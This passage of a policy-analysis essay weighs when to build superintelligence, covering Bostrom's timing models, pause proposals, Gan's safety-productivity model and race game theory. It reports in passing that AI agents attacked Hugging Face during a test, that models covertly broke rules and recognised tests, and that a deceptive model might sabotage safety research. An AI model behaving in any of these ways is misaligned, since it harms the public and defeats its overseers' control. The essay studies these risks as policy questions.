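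The 97 per cent depends heavily on treating a year in the distant future as worth as much as next year. Many economists would discount later years. At 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's formulas make a life expectancy of 40 years worth about 18 years today and a life expectancy of 1,400 years worth only about 33. The limit then falls from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72 per cent.

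Bostrom then allows for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide between immediate death and doubling their remaining years. This lowers the limit to about 61 per cent. The degree of risk aversion he uses comes from studies in health economics, but it is fairly mild. It implies that a person with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and 103 more years, and it is hard to believe that most people would.

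### How long to wait

Bostrom also asks how long people should wait while researchers make the system safer, since the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. The table shows his answers when the risk starts at 50 per cent. Each column after the second adds an assumption to those in the previous column.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Counting years of life only | Discounting by 3 per cent a year | Life after launch is twice as good | People are risk-averse |
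|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

When safety improves quickly, people soon get most of what they could gain by waiting, and their other preferences hardly affect the best delay. When it improves by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on those preferences. If the risk starts at 1 per cent, an immediate launch is best in nearly all of these cases.

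Bostrom expects safety to improve rapidly just after developers have built the system, because researchers could then study it and use it to help them. He expects slower progress later. In one scenario the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 per cent and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

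He advises developers to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios he would even speed up development to reach the productive period sooner.

This advice assumes that a system is fairly safe after it is built and before it is launched. In Bostrom's models, the danger from the system itself comes at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a system can escape while researchers are studying it, building it sooner also brings part of the danger sooner.

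Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. Developers don't know whether the initial risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the remaining risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers launch once a system has passed enough tests, and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Both outcomes are better than those of choosing a launch date in advance, provided that developers hold back a system that fails.

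### When to stop waiting

A simpler model that Binder published in 2021 makes it easier to see what drives these results. It compares a state risk, which builds up for as long as people wait, with a step risk, which they take once, when they launch the system.

Let *h* be the background hazard, the chance per year that people die of something else while they wait. Let *q* be the chance that a launch would go well. People benefit only if they survive the wait and the launch then succeeds. A little more waiting raises *q* but lowers their chance of still being there, so they should wait as long as the proportional gain in *q* is greater than the hazard:

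*q*′/*q* > *h*,

where *q*′ is the yearly increase in *q*. Now suppose that the launch risk, *p* = 1 − *q*, falls each year by a fraction *r* of itself. Then *q*′ = *rp*, and people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*).

If people have 40 years left on average, *h* is 2.5 per cent. If *r* is 10 per cent, they should launch when the risk reaches 0.025/0.125, or 20 per cent. Bostrom's basic model, which also allows for deaths after the launch, gives about 19 per cent.

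But if we care only about whether humanity survives, individual deaths from cancer or old age no longer count towards the hazard, because other people are born. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year, we should wait until the launch risk is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, that means waiting another 30 years.

| Yearly fall in the risk (*r*) | Launch risk if every death counts | Launch risk if only extinction counts | Extra wait |
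|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 71% | 9% | 206 years |
| 10 per cent | 20% | 1% | 30 years |
| 50 per cent | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6 years |

The moral disagreement therefore matters much less if safety research is productive. It would also matter less if the world were more dangerous. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, someone who cares only about humanity's survival would launch at a risk of about 9 per cent, just eight years after someone who counts every death.

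### Existing people and future generations

Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion in a 2003 article, "Astronomical Waste". He argued that if we care about everyone who might ever live, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Civilisation could last for billions of years, so even that delay would use up only a small part of its future, whereas extinction would destroy all of it.

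The two papers are consistent because the 2003 article is mainly about the interests of everyone who might ever exist, while the 2026 paper is about the interests of people who already exist. Binder's rule gives different answers in the two cases because the hazard is different, even if everyone agrees about how dangerous the AI is.

Most people probably care about both existing people and humanity's future. The hazard in the rule then becomes a weighted average of the hazards for the two groups. Someone who gave both equal weight would use a hazard of 1.3 per cent and launch once the risk fell to about 11.5 per cent. Someone who gave the future nine times as much weight would launch at about 3 per cent. So someone could want a much longer wait than Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends without thinking that future generations outweigh everything else.

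Existing people have conflicting interests too. By the same rule, with *r* at 10 per cent, a person who expects to live five more years should accept a launch risk of 67 per cent, while a person who expects to live 60 more should wait until the risk falls to 14 per cent. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner. Jones similarly finds that poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

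How much these people would benefit from superintelligence depends on what would happen to them without it. If medicine were about to cut deaths from ageing by 90 per cent, Bostrom accepts that waiting 50 years might be sensible, because most people alive today could expect to live that long. His case for speed is therefore weakest if specialised AI turns out to be good at medicine.

### Häggström's objections

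Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, was appalled by Bostrom's paper. His main objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which had been central to much of his earlier work. Bostrom's paper says that it covers only existing people, and Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause". It lets Bostrom reply to anyone who calls the conclusions reckless that they follow from one moral view and are not his recommendations.

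*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and it lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm. In a note above the forum version, Bostrom adds that other important factors would affect the best timeline. He had also planned to analyse the interests of future generations, but says this work "might never get done".

Häggström's worry about how policymakers might use the paper is reasonable, because Bostrom ends with a practical slogan that a busy minister is more likely to remember than the note. But this doesn't show that the calculations are mistaken, and there is nothing wrong with working out what one moral view implies.

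Häggström's second, more fundamental objection is that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people when he should have asked what they want. Bostrom's model implies that Häggström, at 58, should be more impatient than a younger man, but Häggström cares about future generations and finds the idea of racing ahead abhorrent. He suspects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would think the question mad rather than answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

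Bostrom thinks people's concern for one another has roughly no net effect on when they would want to launch. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. This is plausible for people alive now, but it doesn't address Häggström's concern for people not yet born, because they can't yet want an earlier launch for anyone's sake.

Bostrom also discusses the view that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from further years, which would make the best delay much longer. He replies that people undervalue long lives because they associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

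The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left. But it may support Häggström as much as Bostrom. Patients who won't give up more than a month of life for excellent health don't seem eager to risk all their remaining years on a launch that might kill them.

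## How much safety does delay buy?

Bostrom and Binder's answers about how long people should wait depend heavily on how fast they assume the danger would fall in the meantime. A delay of a few months could prevent a catastrophe if safety research is productive, but a delay of several years could make one more likely if it isn't.

### State risk and step risk

In Binder's model, the state risk came from other causes of death, and people took the step risk once, at launch. AI development adds state risk, because a dangerous model that keeps running has new chances to escape every month. Each advance to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody has seen before, also carries a step risk. A company takes that risk once, however long it has waited.

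Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so on its own it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Suppose that running today's model carries a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe a month, and that moving to the next model carries a 5 per cent chance. A company that moves after six months runs a total risk of about 6.1 per cent. If it waits twelve months and learns nothing, the total rises to 7.3 per cent. For the extra six months to lower the total risk, the company's research would have to bring the step risk below about 3.9 per cent, or make the current model safer as well.

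Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to develop protections, such as alignment research, better monitoring, or repairs to software that a model might attack.

### Four ways to slow the companies down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the American government to pace frontier AI development. The group is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from about when AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to slow down sharply before then. Their median forecasts for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030.

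| Option | The group's example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | Companies can stockpile training data and keep making their models cheaper to run |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70 per cent for customers, 25 per cent for safety research | Companies may pass off capability research as safety research |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
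| Cap on risk | Less than 1 per cent existential risk per company per month | Somebody has to estimate the risk |

The group's clever answer to the difficulty with the second option is to require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that secretly used that compute to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

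The third option causes the most delay when models are improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may accept this option because they expect it to have little effect. It would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

IFP, a Washington think tank, includes a similar shift of resources in its definition of pacing. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff into new applications of AI, or into making AI research and society safer.

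The AI Futures Project considers the fourth option the best in principle, because it limits the danger itself and leaves companies free to find the cheapest way of reducing it. But 1 per cent a month adds up quickly. A company that used its full allowance every month would run a yearly risk of

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%,

which is more than a thousand times the British limit for a member of the public. If three companies did so, and their risks were independent, the total would be

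1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30%.

The group admits that its threshold is in one sense "enormously high", but defends it by comparing it with its example of a full-speed takeoff, which carries a 75 per cent risk. It supposes a cap could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk per month, their combined risk would reach 40 per cent after about 17 months. If the cap stretched the takeoff from 18 months to 30, the combined risk would reach about 60 per cent, so to keep it near 40 per cent the companies would have to stay well below 1 per cent a month for much of that time.

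Much also depends on the assessors. The group wants several independent ones with the same access as employees, but it expects companies to press them for low estimates. A government could also use a risk assessment to punish a company it disliked, and bias in the assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. Shares of compute are a cruder measure than risk assessments but much easier to check.

### Gan's model

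Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a government could promise both to cap the monthly danger and to limit the delay. He allows a delay of at most a year, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about that long to catch up if American development stopped.

A company in the model divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed it gives them 45, 50 and 5 per cent. Its compute doubles every six months, and its own models speed up its capability research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger of every later model:

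hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−*S*).

Speed here means how much capability the company gains per month. Each time *S* grows by about 0.69, the hazard halves. Gan then works out how many halvings the last and most dangerous model needs:

1. Without any safety knowledge, that model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would happen after 11 days on average.
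2. The cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each.
3. The unprotected hazard is therefore about 57 times the cap, and reducing it that far takes 5.84 halvings.
4. If the company spent all its compute on safety, each halving would take 2.94 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months.
5. It has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.

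A company that spent all its compute on safety could not develop the model, so there is less time than this suggests. The margin also disappears if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan's main figure assumes, and no policy would then make it possible to keep both promises.

Gan assumes that raising safety's share of compute from 5 per cent to 100 per cent, a twentyfold increase, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. Half of what the company normally learns needs no special compute, and extra compute brings diminishing returns on the rest.

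### Learning first and developing later

Under Gan's main policy, the company puts all its compute into safety research for twelve months and builds no stronger AI. It then follows its original development path, reaching each new level of capability exactly a year late. Because it has four times as much compute by then, following that path takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves seven-eighths for safety.

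This policy keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan's main figure. At that minimum, the total chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. At his main figure, it is 2 per cent.

The delay leaves customers with nothing for 30 months. Gan calculates that they lose all the services they would have had in the first two years, but only 13 per cent of those over five years. The five-year figure is so low because compute grows fast enough for most of the services to come near the end of that period. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth.

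He also finds a version in which customers lose less service, for a government that can rule out productivity below his main figure. The company spends only seven and a half months on safety alone, then gives customers 39 per cent of its compute while it develops the stronger models. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of services over five years, but still lose about half over the first two. The risk is 8 per cent.

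All this depends on whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones, which is where people who want to slow down disagree with people who want to stop. The table shows what happens in Gan's model if the company pauses once for twelve months and moves its capability research budget into safety.

| Productivity of safety research as models improve | Knowledge that still protects the final model | Risk if the pause starts at once | Best month to start | Risk with the best start |
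|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | All | 15% | At once | 15% |
| Triples | All | 15% | At once | 15% |
| Stays the same | Half | 31% | 2.1 | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 30% | 9.2 | 27% |

If half the early knowledge becomes useless, the risk after the pause roughly doubles. Starting the pause in a better month offsets little of that increase, so learning whether safety methods carry over to stronger models matters more than timing the pause perfectly.

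The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for later, when smarter AI can help with safety research. But in Gan's main scenario, a pause that starts in the last few weeks of the takeoff makes things worse, because the current model is already very dangerous and anything learned during the pause can only make the little remaining development safer. However, he counts the danger only until the takeoff ends. If the danger continued afterwards, a late pause would be worth more.

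### Guesses in, guesses out

Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's made-up example, most importantly the 40 per cent risk under a cap. He treats the fall in risk from 75 to 40 per cent as the effect of a year's pause, and works backwards to infer that a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger, or about 64 per cent over a year. That would be fast progress even compared with the rates in Bostrom's table, where the yearly fall ranges from 1 to 90 per cent.

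Gan assumes from the start that delay works, so the model can't be evidence that it does. If the group had guessed that a year would reduce the risk only to 60 per cent, the same method would give a productivity less than half as high. With the other inputs unchanged, no policy could then keep both promises.

Gan acknowledges this and calls the numbers judgements rather than estimates. His model is still useful because it shows what a government would need to know. A politician who promises both a strict cap and a short delay is implicitly making a claim about how productive safety research is.

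### What is known about safety productivity

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but researchers have measured easier things. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent. That is about five halvings, nearly as many as Gan's final model needs.

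But halving bad behaviour in a test does not mean halving the chance of catastrophe. The researchers also found that models sometimes behaved better because they recognised the tests, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. Ten months later, newer OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have trained them the same way, the method may not have worked on them, or the faulty exercises that rewarded illicit workarounds may have undone earlier progress. In any of these cases, the company had less protection than the test results might have led it to expect.

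The safety gained from a delay depends on researchers' access to models as well as on time. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. A delay may therefore improve safety much less if most of the people who want to use the extra time work outside the companies.

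AI could make safety research much faster. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers this essential because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. But safety researchers can't check an AI's work by computer, as mathematicians can check a proof, because no program can determine how a model would behave if it had a real chance to take control. A deceptive model might also deliberately do subtly bad research. Researchers would therefore have to spend part of the time they gained checking the work.

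To judge whether a delay is justified, Carlsmith compares how much safety research would reduce the risk from AI with the other dangers people face while they wait. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at around 0.1 per cent. So a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give to future generations. He thinks safety research could easily lower the risk that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

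If the risk starts at 20 per cent, he is probably right. If it starts at 1 per cent, a year of research would have to remove three-quarters of it just to make up for the deaths of existing people during that year. Carlsmith criticises supporters of restraint who would accept a long delay even at 1 per cent without asking how fast the risk is falling.

### Overhang

An overhang is potential progress that builds up unused while something holds developers back. During a pause, manufacturers might keep making chips and researchers finding better methods. When the pause ended, a company could use them all at once and make a much bigger jump in capability than anyone had dealt with before.

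The jump could be large. If compute doubled every six months, a company would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which would make each chip eight times as useful after two years. Together, these gains would equal 128 times the company's original compute. Both rates would probably fall during a pause, because companies would have less reason to buy chips and researchers could run fewer large experiments.

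In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. The company has more compute when it resumes, so it moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster and runs less state risk there. The pause lowers risk only if it begins in roughly the first 13 months. After that, waiting with an already dangerous model adds more risk than moving faster later removes.

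The result also assumes that step risk depends only on how far capability advances, not how fast. People who worry about an overhang expect a sudden jump to be more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, because engineers would have no time to find one model's faults before the next arrived. Gan accepts that faster progress after a pause could add risk if speed matters, so his model doesn't refute their objection.

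A better answer is that a pause need not end all at once. Carlsmith would apply restraint again at each new level of capability, rather than have one long pause and then let everyone race. Gan's learn-then-replay policy also avoids a jump, because the company resumes at its old speed and spends the extra compute on safety. The growth in compute that causes the overhang makes this policy feasible, but somebody would have to stop the company from using the extra compute to go faster.

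Supporters of a pause also reply that a good one would limit both chips and research into better methods. Limiting chips is fairly practical, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones and data centres are hard to hide. Research is much harder to monitor, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was doing it secretly would itself be frightening.

The problem is worse for longer pauses. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group worried that the unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if such an agreement collapsed, so it proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". Carlsmith mentions the similar idea of countries building data centres where others could attack them if the agreement broke down. This would make cheating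 less attractive, but it could turn a dispute about AI into a war.

### How pauses backfire

Overhang is one of fourteen ways Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several others are about credibility. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. If campaigners demanded a pause but didn't get one, and no catastrophe followed, people might ignore later warnings.

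The 2023 letter is an example of this danger, since critics still cite it as premature. But waiting for the perfect moment is also risky, because a government that has never slowed AI development may do it badly the first time. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments practise now by requiring companies to spend 5 to 20 per cent of their compute on safety research. This would cost much less than a pause, and officials would learn how to check compliance.

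Bostrom also worries that badly written rules might lead companies to fill in forms instead of reducing the danger. An exemption for national security might move the work into military projects, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. This concern is realistic, as the European Union's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A government could write a pause without such an exemption, but its armed forces would probably object.

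A pause might also last too long. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing superintelligence to a swimmer who has decided to go in but finds the water too cold and each day thinks tomorrow would be better. The people in charge might do the same indefinitely, especially if they were young and healthy enough to wait. An expiry date would help, because officials would have to argue for extending the pause. But it might also end the pause before anyone had solved the problem it was meant to address.

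Some of his other worries are less convincing. He suggests that a pause could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic, but companies could keep selling the models they already have. He also points out that a pause prolongs dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, but that AI might equally have added worse ones.

Supporters of a pause object that many items on Bostrom's list describe a pause that fails, which doesn't show that going faster would be safer. That is true, but anyone who proposes a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent without a pause, 10 per cent with a good one and 25 per cent with a bad one. Attempting a pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of a good one is better than one in three. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of his fourteen failures is, so we can use his list to design a pause carefully but not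 to decide whether to attempt one.

The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a leading company slowing down by itself and using up some of its lead. This pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy and military secrecy. A worldwide ban could last longest and would be the most likely to become permanent. The safest kind of pause is therefore also the shortest. Bostrom says it is unclear which company is ahead, and that any lead is a few months at most.

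## Does slowing down help if rivals do not?

If Bostrom is right about how small the leads are, a company that slows down alone has a few months before a rival catches up. Whether the rival would also slow down depends on why it is racing. It may want to race whatever anyone else does, in which case only a rule with penalties would stop it. Or it may be racing only because it expects others to, and would stop if it trusted them to stop too.

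### Two games

Suppose two companies or countries each choose between racing to superintelligence and going slowly. The values here are invented. If both go slowly, each gets a result worth 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each has an even chance of winning but spends heavily on the contest, so each can expect 5. But if either side races, there is also a chance *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

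If *p* is 10 per cent, the expected results are as follows, with A's first:

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 6, 6 | 1.8, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 1.8 | 4.5, 4.5 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4.5, although they could both have had 6 by slowing down.

If *p* is 50 per cent, the table changes:

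| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Now A prefers to go slowly if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. This is an assurance game, in which each side slows down if it trusts the other to do the same. A should go slowly only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that B will. If *p* were 80 per cent, A would need to be only 13 per cent sure, because it would have little to gain by racing.

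With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when *p* passes 40 per cent. If winning were worth 7 instead of 10, the threshold would be 14 per cent. So people who think victory would bring enormous power may want to race at a level of danger that would make others stop.

Whether a race starts depends on how dangerous each side believes racing to be, and one side believing the danger is low is enough to start it. If A puts the danger at 10 per cent and B puts it at 50, A will race, and B will race too because it expects A to.

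Both tables assume that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe from 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent, A would do better to go slowly even if B raced.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes racing supporters' view that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) The paper argues that racing increases several risks, that winning may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly suggests that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

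Some company heads talk as if they were in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Hassabis said he was willing to advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Neither gave anything up by saying this, and Amodei has since argued against a pause, partly because of AI's benefits.

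### How much safety would racers give up?

Developers can also race by giving up only some of their precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many they would give up. Each of *n* teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

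Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The authors give longer formulas for teams that know their own skill or everyone's. With *μ* at 2, the chances of disaster are:

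| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of skill levels makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by cutting safety. If all teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, accepting a 70 per cent chance of disaster to stay in front.

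The race is safer when skill matters more, because cutting corners then helps a team less. For two teams with full knowledge and enmity at 1, the risk falls from 67 per cent to 23 per cent as *μ*, the importance of skill, rises from 1 to 4. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But if each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters a lot, more teams can make it safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

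This is a reason to worry about public rankings that show companies exactly how close their rivals are. It isn't a good argument for secrecy in general, because the model leaves out what outsiders could do with the information. METR and Redwood could not have explained the attack on Hugging Face without seeing the agents' transcripts. The model also leaves out shared safety research, which could make every team safer without slowing it down.

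### Racing for a prize that nobody wants

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that competition makes the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they put a larger share into speed when there are more firms. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

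Suppose AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that gives every firm a payoff of −100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner of the race gains 50 and the losers get nothing. Winning is then worth −10 on average and losing is worth −40. A firm with an even chance of winning expects −25 if it stays in the race and −40 if it quits while its rivals continue. It therefore races, even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

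This reasoning fails if quitting makes the catastrophe much less likely. In the example, the firm would do better to quit if that lowered the risk from 40 per cent to below 25 per cent. A company should therefore ask how much it adds to the danger before it says that its restraint would make no difference.

A more hopeful result is that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors' best response is to slow down too. This gives a company a reason to go first even if its rivals have promised nothing. But the rivals have to believe the commitment, and Anthropic can change its mind about its postponed training run at any time. A commitment with a penalty for breaking it would be more convincing.

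The effect of limiting computing power depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of those resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public project that competes with private firms, can sometimes help. But both would concentrate power, which is one of the main objections to strict limits on AI.

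### When rivals can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh ask how far each of two competing firms would advance its technology before stopping for good. The danger comes from the leader's progress and ends when both have stopped. Once its rival has stopped, a firm should continue as long as the percentage increase in its future profits is greater than the added chance of disaster. If another month would raise future profits by 5 per cent, for example, the firm should continue if the added risk is 3 per cent and stop if it is 6 per cent.

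If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, they never race past the point where an evenly matched firm would stop under this rule, because either could stop there knowing that the other would see it and stop too. They may still go further than a single firm would. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a technology level of 1.9, while two rivals could go as far as 3.5, where the hazard rate is nearly twice as high.

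If each firm is slow to learn what the other is doing, the first to stop falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival keeps advancing. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until there is a disaster. Detecting the other's actions quickly can prevent this when each firm knows that the other is rational.

Trust matters too, because each firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Below a certain level of trust, both always race. Above it, better monitoring can at first make them less likely to stop. Two firms might have agreed to stop on the same day, but if each can soon check whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to wait for proof before stopping, so neither does.

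In another example, each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational enough to stop. The firms can still stop together if news takes, on average, more than 2.3 times as long to arrive as a disaster would. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 times the average wait for a disaster, they always race. If it is shorter than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Such a low level of trust is enough only because the example is so dangerous.

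The model's most doubtful assumption is that both firms know the hazard rate. A firm that thinks AI is ten times safer than its rival thinks it is may look just like one that will never stop. The paper also considers state risk, a danger that continues after the firms stop. In that case, the firms stop only if further progress would make the danger grow fast enough. If the technology were very dangerous but no longer getting more dangerous, they would keep racing, because they would face the same danger whether or not they stopped.

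### How long are the leads?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before anyone else did.

| Gap | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
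| Leading company to its nearest rival | A few months at most | Bostrom, 2026 |
| Leading company to its followers | A month or two | Mint's columnist, 2026 |
| United States to the nearest Chinese company | About six months | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
| United States to China | About a year | AI Futures Project, August 2026 |
| United States and China to the next country | A couple of years | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |

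These are judgements rather than measurements, and they could change quickly. A rival that stole the leader's model would close the gap at once. If AI is speeding up its own development, a six-month lead represents more progress now than it did a year ago.

If the follower keeps working at the leader's old speed, a leader with a six-month lead can stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before the follower catches up. At the rate Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's made-up example, six months of safety research would remove about 40 per cent of later danger, and two years would remove about 87 per cent.

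Suppose the leader's system would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if built at full speed, and a less careful rival's would carry 30 per cent. If the leader spends six months on safety research and still finishes first, the risk falls to about 12 per cent. If it waits longer and the rival wins, the risk rises to 30 per cent. Slowing down alone can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but it becomes harmful once the delay lets the rival win. The harm would be smaller if the leader published its safety methods and the rival used them.

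A company's restraint also reduces dangers that don't depend on which company wins the race, such as an attack by its AI agents during a test. If three companies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of a serious accident every month and only one stopped, the combined monthly risk would fall from about 3 per cent to about 2 per cent.

### Washington and Beijing

Bessent argues that the United States cannot pause because China will not, predicting that China would keep going if America stopped alone. He is right if the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game China would also slow down once it believed America had. Even if he is right, China might still accept a pause that bound both countries and that each could verify. China could also make the same argument about the United States, since Trump has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything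 to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

In November, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and it was ordering few. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

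Such controls may lengthen the American lead and so give developers more time for safety research. But the administration treats the lead as a reason to keep going, and the lead improves safety only if developers use the extra time for that research.

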